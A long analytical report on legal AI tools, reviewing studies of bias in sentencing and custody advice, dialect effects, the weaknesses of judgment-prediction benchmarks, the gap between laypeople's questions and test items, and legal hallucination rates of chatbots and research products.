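| Human rights cases by state | Group DRO | 44.9 → 49.8 | 53.2 → 55.0 | 8.3 → 5.2 |
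| Swiss cases by area of law | Group DRO | 56.9 → 52.6 | 69.4 → 57.5 | 9.6 → 5.6 |
| US opinions by political direction | Adversarial removal | 76.6 → 40.3 | 78.1 → 41.0 | 1.6 → 0.8 |

Group DRO worked well for Swiss language groups. For Swiss areas of law, it narrowed the spread by making the predictions worse, even for the group it was supposed to protect. Adversarial removal halved the spread for American opinions but also nearly halved the accuracy. A developer who reported only the spread could present both failures as improvements. No method did best on all four datasets.

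### Chinese judgments with one detail changed

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested directly for unequal treatment. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and savings, the time of the crime, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The attributes had 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions of the cases (1,100 × 161). They left out crimes for which an attribute could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They told 16 models to act as a judge and set a sentence. The main analysis covers 15 of them, with the randomness setting at zero.

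The study measures unfairness in three ways. One is inconsistency, the share of judgments in which changing an attribute changes the sentence. It was 17% for the median model. Some of this is probably noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the measure doesn't subtract this variation.

Bias is a change that tends to go in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it with a regression for each attribute:

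ln(sentence in months + 1) = γ + α × (attribute changed) + β for that judgment + error

Each judgment has its own β, called a fixed effect, which accounts for everything its versions share, such as the crime and the amount stolen. The estimate of α therefore compares each judgment only with altered copies of itself. Because sentence length is on a logarithmic scale, an α of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

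Hu and colleagues ran 96 such comparisons for each model. At their looser threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce about ten significant results per model. The models averaged 26, and 14 of the 15 had more than chance could plausibly explain. This calculation assumes that the 96 results are independent, which is doubtful because they come from the same judgments, but the excess is large.

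Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's errors are larger for one group than for another. Suppose a man and a woman were each sentenced to 150 months, and a model proposes 100 for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is wrong by 50 months in both cases. Thirteen of the 15 models showed significant imbalance at both thresholds the researchers used.

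Most of the individual effects were small. This table converts the coefficients for female defendants in five of the models into months, for a case in which a man would receive five years:

| Model | α for a female defendant | Change in a 60-month sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.045 | 2.7 months shorter |
| GLM 4 | −0.028 | 1.7 months shorter |
| GLM 4 Flash | 0.055 | 3.4 months longer |
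| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 6.7 months longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.108 | 7.0 months longer |

Hu and colleagues write that the models generally treated women more leniently, as human decision-makers did in earlier research, and suggest that model biases tend to mirror those of real courts. But three of these five models treated men more leniently. Two developers each have one model that favoured women and another that favoured men, and it seems unlikely that the same developer's models learned from very different court records. GLM 4 also proposed sentences about 8% shorter when the judge was gay. Chinese judgments don't normally mention a judge's sexual orientation, so the model probably learned that association elsewhere, a possibility Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

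The models' predicted prison sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average. The gender bias of a few months matters to a prisoner, but it is small by comparison. A defendant who relied on one of these predictions would be at greater risk from its general inaccuracy than from its gender bias.

The study's most striking claim is that more accurate models are more biased. If so, developers could not make their tools more accurate without also making them reproduce more of the courts' prejudices. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the average error and the number of significant biases was −0.70, so models with smaller errors tended to have more biases. Much of this correlation is due to one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error and the fewest biases. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42 and is no longer statistically significant. The most accurate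 model, a version of DeepSeek R1, had fewer biases than average.

The way Hu and colleagues counted biases could also produce such a pattern. An erratic model's sentences vary so much that even a real bias may not reach statistical significance. LFM 40B changed its sentence in 59% of comparisons, so it may be as biased as the others but too erratic for the test to detect the bias. The data are compatible with a trade-off between accuracy and fairness but don't establish one. Most of the models were small, and all date from January 2025 or earlier.

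### Advice to divorcing parents

Many people ask chatbots what a court is likely to decide. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four models how the parents should divide the care of their children. In each version, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent or moving the children to Prague without consent. Half of the versions named the parents Adam and Eve, and the others called them Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

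The neutral versions are essential because the two parents' circumstances differ. Parent2 took parental leave, earns less and comes second in the text. The effect of the names is therefore the gap between Adam and Eve minus the gap between Parent1 and Parent2. This table shows the average percentage of care that each model gave to the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra care for Eve linked to the names |
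|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 14.7 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 points |

Llama 3.3 gave Eve more care than Adam, but it favoured Parent2 by the same amount, so the names made no difference on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the widest gap. It gave Adam 27% of the care when he was violent towards Eve, but gave Eve 68% when she was violent towards him. In the neutral version, either parent got about 30% when violent. However, the model favoured Adam on regular intravenous drug use, where it gave him 19% and Eve 5%.

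Some of the widest gaps may be recording errors. Claude Haiku gave a violent Eve 68% but a violent Parent2 about 30%, and it gave a controlling Eve 60% but a controlling Parent2 38%. In both cases, Eve's share is close to what the other parent would have received if Haiku had treated Eve like Parent2. If the model sometimes listed the parents in the opposite order, the researchers' program could have credited Eve with Adam's share. This is hard to check because, for successful runs, Harašta and colleagues generally saved the extracted ratio and not the full reply. They call the results preliminary and ran no significance tests.

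Even the smaller gaps could influence a parent's choices. A father who reads that he can expect a quarter of the care may accept a poor settlement or decide not to go to court. Czech courts awarded sole custody to mothers in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, so a model whose answers favour mothers could be repeating an old pattern in the courts. It could equally be repeating a common belief about parents, since people also discuss custody outside court judgments.

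### Names and dialects

The strongest null result from 2026 comes from outside the legal field. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names to suggest different races and genders. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

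To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some rankings. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. For hiring, but not for lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their results make large racial differences in these tasks unlikely but do not rule out small ones, which would add up over millions of users.

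The models also detected the more obvious tests. When four candidates' files differed only in name or only in a hobby, the models ranked them all equal. Comparing nearly identical files side by side therefore reveals little about how a model ranks real candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking results come from files of varying quality, which made the purpose of the test harder to detect.

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested six models that run on a user's own computer and found a preference for names common among white people. The models chose between two first names to complete a sentence, and gender had a larger effect than race. Such a preference may never affect the advice a model gives to two tenants with different names.

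A tenant's message to a chatbot shows how she writes, even if she leaves out her name. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave models text in African American English or Standard American English and had them make decisions about the person it came from. With few exceptions, the models chose conviction and the death penalty more often for African American English. Those models are several generations old, and no court decides a case from a defendant's dialect alone. Still, Törnberg's more recent test found that all 19 models rated the same sentence as angrier and less professional when it was in African American Vernacular English.

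A user's dialect can also make the answers less accurate. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in several dialects. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points for African American and Singaporean English, depending on the model and the set of questions. Counting only those questions exaggerates the loss, because a model may have guessed some of them correctly and would not always guess right again. But average accuracy also fell across all the questions. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the quality of 34 models' responses differed substantially between the most and least fluent English prompts. The prompts were about writing tasks, which are similar to a tenant's request for help with a letter to her landlord.

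Evidence about current chatbots and realistic legal questions remains thin. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), for example, describes bias in language models' immigration decisions as under-explored.

### What debiasing changes

Sevim and colleagues also tried to remove the gender bias they had found in legal word embeddings. The standard way to do this is to find the direction in the embeddings that separates male from female words and subtract each neutral word's component along it:

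w′ = w − (w · g)g

Here w is the word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. If g is (1, 0) and "lawyer" is (0.3, 0.8), the new "lawyer" is (0, 0.8), which has no gender component. Sevim and colleagues reported that their debiased embeddings still worked for other language tasks.

Subtracting gender from the numbers that represent words removes less bias than it seems to. "Nurse" and "secretary" may have similar numbers because writers have used both mostly for women, and those numbers can stay similar after the subtraction, so a program could still treat the two words alike. Modern models also adjust each word's numbers to its context, so a single correction at the start may not carry through to the answer.

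A developer can address dialect bias by changing the user's question instead of the model. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes a system in which one model rewrites a question in standard English, a second answers it, and the first checks that the answer fits what the user meant. This could help users whom a model would otherwise misunderstand, but the rewriting can introduce new mistakes. If a tenant writes that her landlord "been knowing" about the heat, she means that he has known for a long time. A rewrite that said only "my landlord knows" would omit how long he has known, which may decide her case.

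*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) takes a third approach, adding an opposing argument. Jeong and Lee point out that criminal judgments usually present the prosecution's account and that most defendants in the available datasets are guilty. They assembled 3,412 real South Korean cases to test how models handle acquittals. A leading specialised model predicted guilty verdicts for 82.93% of the innocent defendants. It had been trained on Chinese cases, including artificial acquittals, so its unfamiliarity with South Korean law may explain part of its failure.

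In Jeong and Lee's system, one model plays both the judge and a defence lawyer. The judge first decides whether the defendant's conduct amounts to an offence, then whether it was justified, and then whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each step the lawyer argues for doubt and the judge reconsiders. With one of the models they tried, this cut wrongful findings of guilt in the Korean cases to 16.69%. A separate test shows what the improvement cost:

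| Method | Innocent defendants called guilty | Guilty defendants called innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Structured legal steps | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| The same steps with a defence lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% |

The lawyer made the system more willing to acquit everyone, including the guilty. In criminal law, acquitting the guilty is considered a less serious error than convicting the innocent, so a court might accept the trade-off. But a defendant considering a plea offer needs realistic odds and could be badly misled. The first row also complicates the claim that guilt-heavy text produces guilty verdicts, because the model acquitted most of the guilty defendants when the researchers simply asked it for a verdict.

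### Cases that never reach a court

Even a tool that predicts accurately could distort the record that later tools learn from. If lawyers use it to turn away people who will probably lose, courts never rule on those people's claims. The next version then has fewer such cases to learn from, and nobody finds out which of those people would have won.

The loss would be greatest for new legal arguments. A tool trained on American opinions in 1969 would have predicted, correctly for most courts, that broken heating was no defence to unpaid rent. If every tenant's lawyer had acted on that prediction, nobody would have argued the appeal in *Javins* that changed the rule a year later. In 2005 the California Supreme Court considered Emily B.'s claim for child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins conceived during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father",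 and no California court had decided a case like Emily's, so a tool that looked for similar past wins would have found none. The court reasoned by analogy from disputes about other unusual families and ruled that Elisa had to pay.

Lawyers already screen clients without software. In the mid-2010s, American employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims to disputes about unpaid wages, which are easier to prove, and some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Software that scores clients' chances could make this screening more uniform. For instance, if tenants with old criminal convictions have usually lost their eviction cases, a tool might rate such a tenant's chances as low, and every office that used it might turn her away. A lawyer who met her might notice that her landlord had served the papers incorrectly.

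Better prediction might also bring more cases to court. Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in Florida, discovered by accident that some of his clients were owed overtime pay, and built one of the country's busiest practices in such claims. Software that searched for patterns in past cases might find other overlooked claims without relying on luck. More reliable odds could also let a firm take on a risky case, knowing its other cases were safe.

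Which effect is stronger probably depends on who uses the tool. A lawyer who is paid only after winning has good reason to decline a claim with a 10% chance of success. An organisation that wants to change the law might choose the same claim because courts have always rejected it.

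## Whether test scores show that a tool is ready

To support the claim that a legal tool works, developers usually cite a test score, such as the share of court decisions it correctly predicts or exam questions it correctly answers. A high score may still mean little to a tenant if the test gave the tool better information than she could, or scored it on something other than what she needs to know. Much of the research on judgment prediction has both problems.

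### Predicting a decision from the court's own account

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict that court's decisions from text alone. The court hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers took 584 published cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, or private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of them. The researchers' program counted words and short phrases, grouped related ones into topics, and learned which tended to accompany a violation. It was right 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

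Predictions based on the court's description of what had happened to the applicant were correct more often (about 76%) than those based on its section on the law (62%), although many cases had no separate law section. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules.

But the court writes that description itself, so the study is open to Mahari and colleagues' objection about facts written with the outcome in mind. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", but thought the risk was limited because the court mostly relies on the findings of national courts, can't openly show bias, and describes facts that the parties rarely dispute. These are good reasons to expect an honest account but weaker reasons to trust the 79%, since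 a model can learn from small differences in emphasis that no party would bother to dispute.

The researchers used judgments because they could not get the original applications, so their data left out cases that never reached judgment. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and issued 891 judgments on the merits, or roughly 94 failed applications for each judgment. A person deciding whether to apply would mainly need to know how likely the court was to reject or strike out the application, which the model could not estimate.

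Masha Medvedeva and her co-authors call this kind of work classification, because the model sorts cases that a court has already decided. They reserve "forecasting" for predictions from text that existed before the decision. Forecasting is possible for the Strasbourg court because it publishes descriptions of pending cases, generally years before it rules on them. Forecasting is much harder for models than classification. In a 2023 survey of more than 150 papers, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions.

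*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) includes a test that is closer to a litigant's position. The model gets a list of the evidence each side submitted, instead of the facts the court found, and predicts whether the court will grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. But someone must still have collected that evidence, and the tenant may not realise that her phone records could show she called her landlord about the heating.

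### Misleading cues and bad labels

A model can also score well by relying on how a court formats its documents. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined a later dataset of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without considering whether the state had violated anyone's rights. The dataset still labelled them "non-violation".

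Suppose guards beat a prisoner, who then applies to the court a week after the deadline. The dataset would record the case as one in which the state did nothing wrong, which is a clear example of label bias. A model trained on the dataset could predict the label correctly and badly mislead another prisoner who still has time to apply.

A model could also identify many of the inadmissible cases without using anything about the complaint. Almost all inadmissible cases began with a formulaic sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, that information appeared in an earlier section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented" was therefore a strong clue to the label, and so were the paragraph numbers, which were lower in inadmissible cases.

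To remove such clues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers and trained simple models to find the words that best predicted the result. They repeatedly removed those words and retrained the models to find the next best. An expert on the court then sorted the words by whether they were legally relevant. Finally, the researchers used adversarial training, the method Chalkidis and colleagues tried for group fairness, to make the main model discard the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the identity of the accused state.

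The corrected models relied more on the passages that legal experts considered important. However, the procedure removes only the clues that somebody notices. It also doesn't remove the circularity, because court staff draft the facts during the proceedings but don't finalise them until the court has decided.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Another difficulty with using experts' judgments as the standard is that experts disagree. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases. For each right allegedly violated, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction, producing 76 pairs of highlighted texts.

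The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each highlight a fifth of the words. By chance, both would highlight 4% of the words and neither would highlight 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. The average kappa in the study was 0.24, and only 13 of the 76 pairs reached even moderate agreement.

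Xu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to missing legal context, and carelessness probably explains little of it. The specialists wanted to know, for example, which complaint was the main one and which part of the right to a fair trial was at issue. The court's database had incomplete information about the alleged violations for about a quarter of the sampled cases. Some disagreement would remain even with full information, because the convention is deliberately abstract and lawyers can reasonably read it in different ways.

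Most earlier datasets of this kind relied on one expert, so a model could score lower for agreeing with a second, equally qualified expert. The models that Xu and colleagues tested agreed poorly with both specialists, even when the models predicted outcomes accurately. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most consequential labels, such as which precedent controls a case, are also the hardest for trained readers to assign.

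### The tenant's question, asked two ways

Most tests also start from a question that a lawyer has already put in order. Suppose the tenant lives in Colorado and found the court papers on 3 February. A lawyer might write:

"A residential tenant in Colorado was served on 3 February with a summons and complaint for possession, based on two months' unpaid rent. The heating has not worked since November. She told the landlord several times by phone but never in writing. When must she respond, and can she raise the heating as a defence?"

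The tenant might write:

"my landlord is kicking me out but he never fixed the heat so i shouldnt owe him anything right?? what do i do"

| Detail | Lawyer's version | Tenant's version | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Colorado | Missing | Which law applies |
| Stage of the dispute | Court papers served on 3 February | "kicking me out" | Whether she has a deadline, and when it is |
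| Notice of the defect | Phone calls, nothing in writing | Missing | Whether the defence is available |
| Effect of the broken heating | An open question | Assumed to cancel the rent | Whether she brings money to court |

The tenant's message could equally come from someone whose landlord has only threatened her, or has illegally changed the locks. A lawyer would find out what had happened before answering. The lawyer's version also leaves out the tenant's belief that she owes nothing, so a test that uses only that version can't show whether the tool would correct that belief.

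In *Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants* (2020), Branting, Balhana and colleagues measured how much a professional's work on a complaint can matter. They obtained 5,842 complaints about attorney misconduct from a US state bar association and tried to predict which ones its staff would close without an investigation. Staff had read each complaint and assigned codes for the rules the attorney had allegedly broken. The scores below are correlations between predictions and results, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

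| Information the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The complainant's own account | 0.023 |
| Other details, such as earlier complaints against the attorney | 0.116 |
| Those details and the account | 0.153 |
| The staff's codes | 0.376 |
| The codes and the account | 0.376 |

The complainants' accounts alone were almost useless to the model, and they added nothing once it had the codes. Branting and colleagues conclude that people without lawyers seldom know which facts they need to establish. But the study's methods mostly counted words and phrases, and a current language model would interpret the complaints far better. Some of the codes' advantage may also be circular, if staff coded complaints differently when they thought them hopeless.

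### Exam questions with typos and scenery

AI companies have promoted their models' results on bar exams, the licensing tests for American lawyers. Koenecke and colleagues cite the objection that answering bar exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Lou and Shin develop a version of this objection for people without lawyers. They distinguish legal reasoning, which is applying law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes turning a confused story into such a question. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, measure only legal reasoning because their questions are already well formed. Lou and Shin therefore treat a benchmark score as an upper bound on performance. Claims about access to justice depend on a lower bound, which is how well a model handles the kind of message a tenant would send.

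In a 2011 Federal Judicial Center survey, chief judges and court clerks reported that self-represented litigants often filed papers that were hard to read, left out important information and buried the main facts in a long narrative. Computer scientists have separately found that language models lose accuracy under similar conditions. For example, models use a fact in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than one at the beginning or end.

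To illustrate the gap, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions in English from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They gave three OpenAI models the original questions and then versions altered in three ways:

- They put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, so that one answer option began "Paiyng a remuneraton".
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
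- They inserted two scenery sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell, though some models did better with more typos than with fewer, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin expect realistic messages to cause more trouble than descriptions of scenery, because a sunset is easy for a model to recognize as irrelevant to a contract, while a tenant's story about an earlier argument with her landlord is harder to rule out.

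They describe the test as far from definitive and draw no firm conclusions from it. The three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, were small and already old by 2026. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so models a few points apart could easily swap ranks by chance. Few people misspell every second word. The altered questions still contained every fact needed to answer them, whereas the tenant's biggest problem is the facts she leaves out. A multiple-choice format gives a model no credit for asking which state she lives in.

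Lou and Shin also warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because people who can ask a well-formed question would gain most. This is plausible but untested. A tenant without a lawyer might still be better off, even if lawyers gained more. In a lawsuit, however, her landlord's lawyer may be using the same model, and she could lose the case because he gains more from it.

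### Facts the user leaves out

When a question lacks essential facts, a model should ask for them or abstain. Lou and Shin cite research by Yang and colleagues (2025) as showing that models "silently supply assumed values for omitted facts" 41.1% of the time. They appear to have misread the figure. Yang and colleagues present it as how often models meet a requirement that the prompt didn't state, which is a partial success. Requirements for an answer also differ from facts about a case, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would guess which state the tenant lives in.

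Yang and colleagues also found that incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results after a change to the model or the prompt. A chatbot that handled the tenant's vague message well in January might therefore handle it badly after an update in February, even if its score on complete exam questions had risen.

The evidence on abstention is stronger. According to Lou and Shin, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason through problems made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and that larger models were little better at it than smaller ones. Joren and colleagues (2025) found that leading models often made up an answer when they had too little information, and became more confident when given extra information that was still insufficient. A tenant who writes three paragraphs about her landlord but leaves out the date on the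 papers may therefore get a confident, made-up answer.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the 24% can't be treated as current. But the attorneys who reviewed conversations for Escher and colleagues said that leading models of 2026 still had the underlying weakness.

### Questions from the public

Several legal datasets begin with the public's questions, so Lou and Shin overstate the problem when they write that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions shaped by lawyers. *STARD* (2024) tests whether a system can find the right Chinese statute for real queries from non-lawyers. *LegalMALR* (2026) uses a set of 118 Chinese queries, including 60 from users of a commercial legal service and 28 that an existing search product had failed to answer properly. However, its makers first removed malformed queries, which some of the people who most need help may write.

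Two Belgian datasets show how much lawyers can shape even a question in everyday language. *A Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset in French* (Louis and Spanakis, 2022) describes the first, BSARD, which was built with Droits Quotidiens, an organisation that explains the law to the public. The organisation receives about 4,000 emails a year from people with legal problems. Its six legal experts identify common problems and write a "model" question for each, worded as a layperson might ask it. They then find the relevant articles of Belgian law and write an answer. BSARD contains 1,108 of these questions and 22,633 articles from 32 legal codes.

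The questions are therefore based on real problems but aren't people's own messages. Their median length is 14 words, and somebody has already worked out what the problem is. "Should I install fire detectors?" appeared four times in the original collection, once each for tenants and landlords in Wallonia and in Brussels. To tell such questions apart, Louis and Spanakis added a sentence such as "I am tenant in Brussels" to the beginning. The tenant left this kind of detail out of her message.

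Louis and Spanakis scored search systems by recall, the share of the relevant articles that appeared among the first 100 results. The best keyword search scored 51.3%, and the best model trained on their BSARD dataset scored 74.8%. Even perfect recall wouldn't guarantee an answer. They give the example of a landlord who asks whether noise is a ground for evicting tenants. The statutes may set no noise threshold, so the landlord would need to look at past cases, which BSARD does not contain.

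The second dataset, LLeQA, tests written answers as well as search. *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2023) expanded the collection to 1,868 questions and 27,942 articles and added the experts' answers. The answers average 264 words, compared with 15 for the questions, partly because the experts cover several possible situations when a question doesn't say which one applies. This is a sensible way to deal with missing facts, but someone with a deadline could find a long list of possibilities hard to use.

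Louis and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation to answer the questions, giving the models five articles of law for each. On average, those five included only 48.6% of the relevant articles, so the models often lacked much of the law they needed. An automatic score then compared each answer's wording with the expert's. Vicuna and WizardLM, which scored highest before any extra training, also wrote the most convincing answers, in excellent French. But when the researchers closely read the answers to ten sample questions, they found that many of the facts, dates, sources and conditions in these two models' answers appeared to be invented, despite the models' high scores.

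These were small models from 2023, so their error rate can't be used to estimate how often today's chatbots make mistakes. Louis and colleagues warned about how people would use such systems. "Premature deployment", they wrote, "poses a tangible risk to laypersons", who might rely on the guidance uncritically and make their situation worse. For that reason, they restricted LLeQA to research.

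## How often legal answers are wrong, and whether laypeople can tell

A wrong legal answer does less harm if the person who gets it notices the mistake. The tenant could probably find out whether a case exists, but she would struggle to tell whether a real case is still good law. Chatbots now make fewer errors than in 2024 on some kinds of legal question, but they still made many in tests published in 2026, often of the kinds a layperson is least likely to spot.

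### Kinds of error

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that legal hallucination covers more than invented cases, the usual description, because a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. The source must also support the claim, come from the right jurisdiction and date, and have enough authority. For example, a dissenting opinion can't support the same claim as a controlling statute.

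How easily the tenant could catch an error depends on what she would have to look up:

| Error | How it could look in her case | What she would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | A Colorado eviction case that does not exist | A search for the case name, though databases also lack some real decisions |
| Real case misdescribed | *Javins* cited as a ban on evicting anyone without heat | The ability to find and understand the opinion |
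| Wrong jurisdiction | Another state's deadline | The date on her court papers, or an answer that names the state |
| Outdated law | The old rule that she owes rent whatever the landlord fails to repair | A database that flags overruled cases |
| Missed deadline or defence | Advice about repairs that never mentions the court date | Her court papers for the deadline; legal knowledge for the defence |
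| Mistaken premise accepted | Agreement that no heat means no rent | A reason to doubt what she already believes |

A layperson could catch an invented case or a wrong deadline if they thought to check. Other errors are much harder to see, and research tools made for lawyers have made them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Westlaw tool that reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided on a question about loan collateral. Lexis+ AI, a rival product, presented a California decision on car searches as still valid while citing the case that had overruled it. It also described Missouri's ban on camping on state land, citing the decision that had struck the ban down.

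A user who clicked on those citations would have found real cases. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider errors that cite real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they take more work to find. They also saw the Westlaw tool state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software hid citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would remove the clue a careful reader needs to spot the error.

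### Error rates in 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on more than 800,000 questions about 15,000 randomly selected federal cases. Some were simple, such as which court decided a case. Others required knowledge of the opinion, such as whether it agreed with another case. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, the models did little better than random guessing.

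For harder questions, such as what a case held, the researchers had no answer key. They asked each question twice and counted a pair of contradictory answers as an error, because at least one had to be wrong. This method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so the 63% error rate it found on central holdings is a minimum.

These figures don't mean that a chatbot of the time gave wrong advice in 58% of conversations, because few tenants ask who wrote an opinion and the models had to answer from memory, without a search. The pattern of errors is more relevant to a tenant. The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on federal trial courts, and they were more accurate on the courts that cover New York and California than on those in the middle of the country. The state trial courts that handle evictions are even more obscure. The models were also overconfident. GPT-4's confidence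 exceeded its accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduced the errors but left many. Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial research tools on 202 questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Grading the answers by hand required legal training. They counted an answer as false or misleading if it contained a factual error or cited a source that did not support it.

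| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | False or misleading | False or misleading, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column follows from the others and changes the ranking. Practical Law misled users about as rarely as Lexis because it left most questions without a complete answer. Almost half of the complete answers it did give were wrong. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances for a mistake.

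### How far the rates have fallen

The fall since 2024 can't be reduced to one number, because the newer studies ask different questions. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli examined eight retrieval-augmented systems. The questions concerned the European Union's data protection regulation, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The researchers used a benchmark of 317 questions and then 142 more that an outside legal expert had written. This table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim for six of the systems:

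| Search method and model | Data protection, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | Data protection, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Meaning, Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Meaning, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
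| Meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions confirm their benchmark results. This is broadly true for the small Llama model, which did badly throughout. The conclusion is harder to accept for GPT-5 with keyword search, which had the lowest rate on the civil code benchmark but made unsupported claims in a third of its answers to the expert's questions. GPT-4, an older model, did better on both sets of expert questions.

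An unsupported claim may still be true, so these percentages are not rates of wrong advice. Das and colleagues also counted only the claims that the evidence contradicted, and by that measure GPT-5 usually did slightly better than GPT-4 on the expert's questions. This stricter rate should never be higher than the rate for all unsupported claims, yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code benchmark it is 16.6%, against 8.3%, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, so a reader would have to find one bad sentence among several good ones.

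Running old and new models on the same questions gives a fairer comparison over time. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) took passages in which an American court cites a case and summarises what it held, removed the summary, and asked models to choose the right one from five. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was wrong 32.6% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model available in October 2026, was wrong 11.8% of the time, a fall of almost two-thirds.

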